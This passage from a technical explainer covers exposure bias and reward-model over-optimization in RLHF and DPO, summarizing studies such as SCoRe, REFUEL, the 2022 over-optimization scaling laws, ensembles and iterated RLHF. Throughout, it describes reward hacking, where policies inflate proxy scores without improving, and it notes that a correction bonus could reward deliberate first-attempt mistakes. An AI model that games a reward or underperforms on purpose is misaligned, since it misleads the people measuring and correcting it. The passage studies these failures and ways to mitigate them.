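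Training on the model's own errors was not enough either. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's first and second attempts improved together, and it soon stopped changing its answer. A model can earn the full reward on training problems either by learning to correct errors or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Kumar and colleagues call the second outcome behavior collapse.

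SCoRe prevents it in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep first attempts close to the starting model's, so there are still errors to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second one:

$$\alpha\,\big(r_2 - r_1\big)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without the first stage, the gain between attempts was 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus it was 2.6.

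This bonus could encourage deliberate mistakes. With $\alpha = 2$, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first attempts also improved.

Most errors still went uncorrected. SCoRe fixed 14.5% of its wrong first attempts, compared with 11% for the model trained on paired answers, and much of its advantage came from keeping right answers unchanged. Revision still helped. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts gained 7.4 points, while using half the budget to revise the other half gained 10.5. Errors affect newer models less. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little accuracy after seeing a wrong solution.

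### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, the prefix includes the assistant's earlier replies and the user's reactions to them. Developers often train the policy only on the last reply and take the rest of the conversation from a dataset, so the policy learns to continue conversations that another model had.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, proposed a method called REFUEL to correct this. The policy talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn and writes two alternative replies, $y$ and $y'$. It then finishes both conversations, and a reward model gives the finished conversations scores $R$ and $R'$. The loss is

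$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated it, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Because both conversations share $s$, the difference in their scores is on average the difference in value between the two replies. A reward model that can only judge whole conversations can thus provide a signal for a single turn.

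The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways with the same squared loss. GPT-4 then compared each version's replies with those of the original model at every turn of 500 simulated conversations. The table shows win rates.

| Earlier turns written by | Replies compared | Turn trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Dataset's | Last | 51.6% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
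| Dataset | Policy's | Last | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Policy | Policy's | Last | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Dataset | Policy's | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Policy (REFUEL) | Policy's | Any | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Replacing the recorded history with the policy's own, while still training only the last turn, raised the average win rate by 2.7 points. The win rate fell at the first turn and rose by 9.4 points at the fifth, which is the pattern exposure bias would produce. The average gain was 2.0 points with the DPO loss and 3.7 with a third loss. Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the agreement among the three losses is more convincing than the result from any one of them.

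Replacing recorded replies with the policy's own helped more than replacing the history, adding 4.8 points with this squared loss and 5.9 with DPO. Developers who can't simulate whole conversations may therefore get much of the benefit by replacing only the replies, at least in short conversations.

Replacing the assistant's replies in a recorded conversation creates a problem like the misaligned targets of scheduled sampling, because the user's next message still responds to the original reply. Gao and colleagues accepted this problem in a second experiment, in which they fixed the user's questions in advance. REFUEL still had the highest win rates, but this setup can't teach a model to respond to a user who points out its mistake.

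Agents face the same mismatch, but with the results of searches and other actions instead of the user's messages. In a recorded transcript, those results come from someone else's actions. Zhai and colleagues trained one search agent by reinforcement learning on its own searches and fine-tuned another on expert solutions. The first did better on two-step questions, and the mismatch may be one reason why.

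### When do preferences between whole responses teach recovery?

Preference training can teach a model to recover only if the compared responses contain errors and differ in how they handle them. The table shows how the DPO update treats the repair in three pairs.

| Chosen | Rejected | Effect on the next word after "She poured the cup" |
|---|---|---|
| She poured the tea into a cup | She poured the cup into a cup | "Into" becomes less likely, but nothing shows what to write instead |
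| She poured the tea | She poured the cup of tea | "Of", which repairs the error, becomes less likely |
| She poured the cup of tea | She poured the cup into a cup | "Of" becomes more likely and "into" less likely |

Only the last kind of pair teaches the policy to repair errors, and such pairs may be rare. Suppose a policy makes a serious error in 20% of its responses and repairs one in ten of those errors. If developers sample two responses independently, 0.7% of pairs contain one repaired error and one unrepaired error, while 3.2% contain one repaired error and one response with no serious error. If the judge prefers the error-free response, training on those pairs makes the repair less likely. The data then contain more than four pairs that discourage repair for each one that encourages it.

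RLHF has a similar problem if the reward model gives a lower score to a response with a visible correction. Suppose a clean response scores 1, a repaired one 0.8 and an unrepaired one 0, and the average score is 0.816. REINFORCE with that average as its baseline then makes the repaired response slightly less likely. If the reward instead depends only on the final answer being correct, the repaired response scores 1 against an average of 0.82 and becomes more likely. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning on checkable problems has produced models that correct themselves.

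Sampling both responses from the same flawed beginning makes useful comparisons much more common. If the policy repairs one error in ten, 18% of pairs that start just after an error will contain one response that repairs it and one that doesn't. REFUEL already compares replies to a shared history, but it picks the turn at random instead of looking for errors. The flawed beginnings should come from the current policy, since the model that learned to repair another model's programs got worse at revising its own.

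## Does the mismatch reappear in the reward model?

Training on the current policy's responses removes the mismatch in the policy's prefixes, but it can create one in the reward model. A reward model trained on earlier models' responses has to score text unlike its training data. This is covariate shift, as exposure bias is, but a reward model doesn't continue its own output. Its errors affect its later inputs only through the policy, which learns to write responses that the reward model overrates.

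### How the shift arises

1. The starting model writes pairs of responses, and people mark the better one in each pair.
2. The reward model learns to predict these labels.
3. The policy changes so that its responses score higher.
4. The reward model scores the new responses using what it learned from the old ones.
5. If it overrates some of them, the policy writes more like them, and the process continues from step 3.

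Suppose the quality of an answer rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, and all the labeled answers are 50 to 150 words long. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher ranks every labeled pair correctly. It would also rank held-out pairs of the same kind correctly, so the usual accuracy test would reveal no problem. But a policy trained to maximize its score would keep lengthening its answers well past 200 words.

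Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the problem can remain even with unlimited data. Let $L_\pi(r)$ be the average loss of reward model $r$ on pairs written by policy $\pi$, and let $r_1$ be the best available reward model for the starting policy $\pi_1$. For any later policy,

$$L_{\pi}(r_1) \;\ge\; \min_r L_{\pi}(r)$$

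and the two sides are generally equal only before the first update. The argument assumes that no available reward model matches human preferences exactly. If one did, unlimited data would identify it, because a language model gives every response some probability. The theory of behavior cloning has a similar divide between a model class that contains the expert and one that doesn't.

BLEU applies the same formula to every output, however unusual, and has no training data for outputs to drift away from. Models can still game it, as MIXER's metric-specific gains suggest, and it may agree less with human judgment on outputs optimized for it. But an output identical to the reference gets the top score, so at least one of the highest-scoring outputs is a good translation, whereas a reward model's highest-scoring response could be nonsense.

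### The over-optimization curves of 2022

Measuring this effect with human judges would have required many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure true quality.

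They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. The other method was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

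where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$.

The paper plots the fitted coefficients without giving their values, so the table uses made-up ones, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Candidates, $n$ | KL divergence, in nats | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
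|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sampling ten candidates achieves most of the possible gain. With 60,000, the selected response has a higher proxy score than with fewer candidates, but a third of the gain in true quality is lost. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with 60,000.

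One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Single questions don't follow the curve neatly, though. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge response. The gold model is evidently imperfect too, and the experiment doesn't measure how far its scores differ from people's judgments.

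Larger proxies allowed more optimization before quality fell. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, and the benefit of a larger proxy appeared as a smaller $\beta$. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the proxies, but using 8,000 different ones did. A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak at about the same KL divergence.

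Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores is ordinary prediction error. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects for noise as much as for quality, so on average only half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in quality. But quality would still rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the eventual fall in gold score mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, although noise with a different distribution could also cause a fall.

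### Over-optimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF with seven penalty strengths. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

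With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The policy had not yet seen any pair twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

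In these methods, the policy also scores responses. Its implicit reward for a response is the score in the DPO loss: $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference model's, where $\beta$ is again the penalty weight. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this reward equals $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. For a fixed $\beta$, the average therefore rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference model, even if its responses get worse.

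Errors in offline DPO have a different cause from those in RLHF. In RLHF, a separate reward model scores new responses during training, so the policy can find a response that the reward model overrates and learn to repeat it. Offline DPO never scores a response from outside the dataset, but its loss leaves the probabilities of such responses almost unconstrained, as the runaway policy showed.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that length alone explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models. This suggests that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features, which may stop being useful on unfamiliar text. Quality still declined when they added a penalty for long responses, so length was not the only cause.

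### Accuracy on old and new responses

Developers usually judge a reward model by how many stored pairs of responses it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that this measure can mislead. Reward models that were accurate on stored responses but inaccurate on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which scores rise but responses don't improve.

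A reward model needs to give the policy's responses sufficiently different scores as well as rank them accurately. The same paper finds that the variance of the scores predicted how fast the reward rose during training, while accuracy alone did not. If a reward model ranks all the responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy gets little signal, much as in GRPO when every response in a group has the same reward.

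The shift can occur without training the policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a reward model may be accurate on typical responses from the reference model but not on the ones best-of-$n$ selects. Selection favors responses that the reward model overrates, so the reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the selected response.

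In a larger recent experiment on judges in online DPO, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to choose the better of two stories. Some models gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on story rankings from Reddit votes, provided the correct labels. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

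In seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge produced a policy with a higher peak rating from the gold judge than the other judge did. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges of the same size. The ratings are Elo scores, calculated from wins in pairwise comparisons.

| Judge | Peak rating | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, with training as a judge | 803 | 501 |
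| Reasoning, without that training | – | 542 |
| Verdict only, with training as a judge | 961 | – |
| Verdict only, without that training | 476 | – |

Training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy on stored stories from 60.0% to 83.2%, but the policy trained with that judge was rated lower than the policy trained with the untrained judge. All these policies learned from their own fresh responses, so online DPO can remove the policy's prefix mismatch while still relying on a judge that learned only from human-written stories.

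The comparison between judge types is less certain. Like the verdict-only judges, the gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning and was trained by supervised fine-tuning, so those judges may share its mistakes. A limited test with a different judge was inconclusive. The decline from 803 to 501 doesn't depend on that comparison, but human readers might not have noticed the decline.

### How much drift should the KL penalty allow?

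The KL penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping. Policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold score with or without the penalty, so it limited the damage without allowing a better policy. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

The right limit depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simplified problem in which the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

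$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. If $pM$ is 1,000, a budget above 7.6 nats can't raise this ceiling. If $pM$ is a million, the useful budget is 14.5 nats, but the ceiling is only 38% higher. So a developer with more labels can let the policy move further, but the extra gain is modest.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, plus a constant. With error-free labels, this formula explained at least 97% of the variation across datasets. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and policy training may behave differently. The formula also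 gives only an upper bound, which explains why gains run out but not why quality then falls.

### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and give lower scores to responses on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two ways to do this: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. In best-of-$n$ sampling, neither method led to over-optimization, while plain averaging did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, both methods reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

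Ensembles take more compute to run, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three output layers and obtained gold scores similar to those from three separate networks.

Disagreement among the reward models is useful only if they make different mistakes. In the length example, every model in the ensemble could learn that longer answers are better and then overrate a 400-word answer. Training more models on the same pairs doesn't supply the missing evidence about long answers.

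### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels. They periodically retrain the reward model and weight each stored pair by

$$\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_1(y^- \mid x)}$$

so that pairs the current policy would be more likely to write count for more. With unlimited data, this finds the best available reward model for the current policy. It outperformed ordinary PPO and DPO on summarization and chatbot tasks, as well as WPO, which applies a related weighting to the DPO loss.

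The ratios are even harder to control here than for single responses, because each weight is the product of two ratios. The method can flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which makes training more stable but corrects less of the shift. Weighting also can't show that a 400-word answer is too long if no stored answer is longer than 150 words.

### Fresh labels

New labels on the current policy's responses can supply that evidence. The 2022 formula gives a prediction of how much they should help. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same. The total gain is then

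$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The second stage adds $0.69\beta d$ to the gain, the third $0.41\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\beta d$. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the stages became too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Gains were small after three rounds, as the formula would suggest, and some over-optimization remained.

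Training each new reward model on labels from all rounds worked best. But this also gave it more data, so the advantage doesn't show that the variety of the old labels helped. Using only the latest labels clearly improved on the first round without using more labels per reward model, which is better evidence that freshness itself matters.

The best version restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round. When training continued from the previous policy instead, the policy could not recover from over-optimization in the second round. It had also lost entropy, so it had few alternatives to explore. A better reward model may therefore not be enough to repair a policy already damaged by a worse one. Restarting also departs from the formula, which assumes that each stage starts where the last one ended.

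Ensembles added little to refreshing. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models from all rounds worked about as well as using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, ensembles came close to the results of pooling all the labels.

### How close is this to DAgger?

Collecting fresh labels and pooling them with earlier data closely follows DAgger's steps. Because the reward model's task is to rank responses, a comparison gives it the correct answer, as DAgger's expert would. A comparison is weaker supervision for the policy, because a labeler can only choose between the responses shown, while DAgger's expert can name a good action the policy would never have tried.

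Comparisons also miss any flaw that both responses share. Suppose every response from the current policy opens with needless flattery, and no response in the old pairs does. A fixed penalty for flattery then cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula in every new pair. Pooling the old and new pairs doesn't help, because no pair in either set differs in flattery. To reveal the penalty, the labeler would have to compare an old response with a new one.

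*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) pairs the updated policy's outputs with the previous policy's. Training the reward model on these pairs alone slightly reduced its performance, while the policy's performance fell less. The paper suggests that pairs from the initial round help prevent forgetting, while the newer pairs better guide further updates.

DAgger's guarantee is that it finds a policy that does well in the states that policy reaches, but this doesn't carry over to a policy trained against a refreshed reward model. The reward model may rank the latest policy's responses accurately, but the next round of optimization changes those responses. Shorter rounds reduce this mismatch but require more frequent labeling.

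DAgger's expert is also unaffected by the learner, whereas in repeated RLHF the policy's outputs become training data for the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this loop as a game between the policy and the reward model. It proposes a penalty based on how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining on the policy's output.
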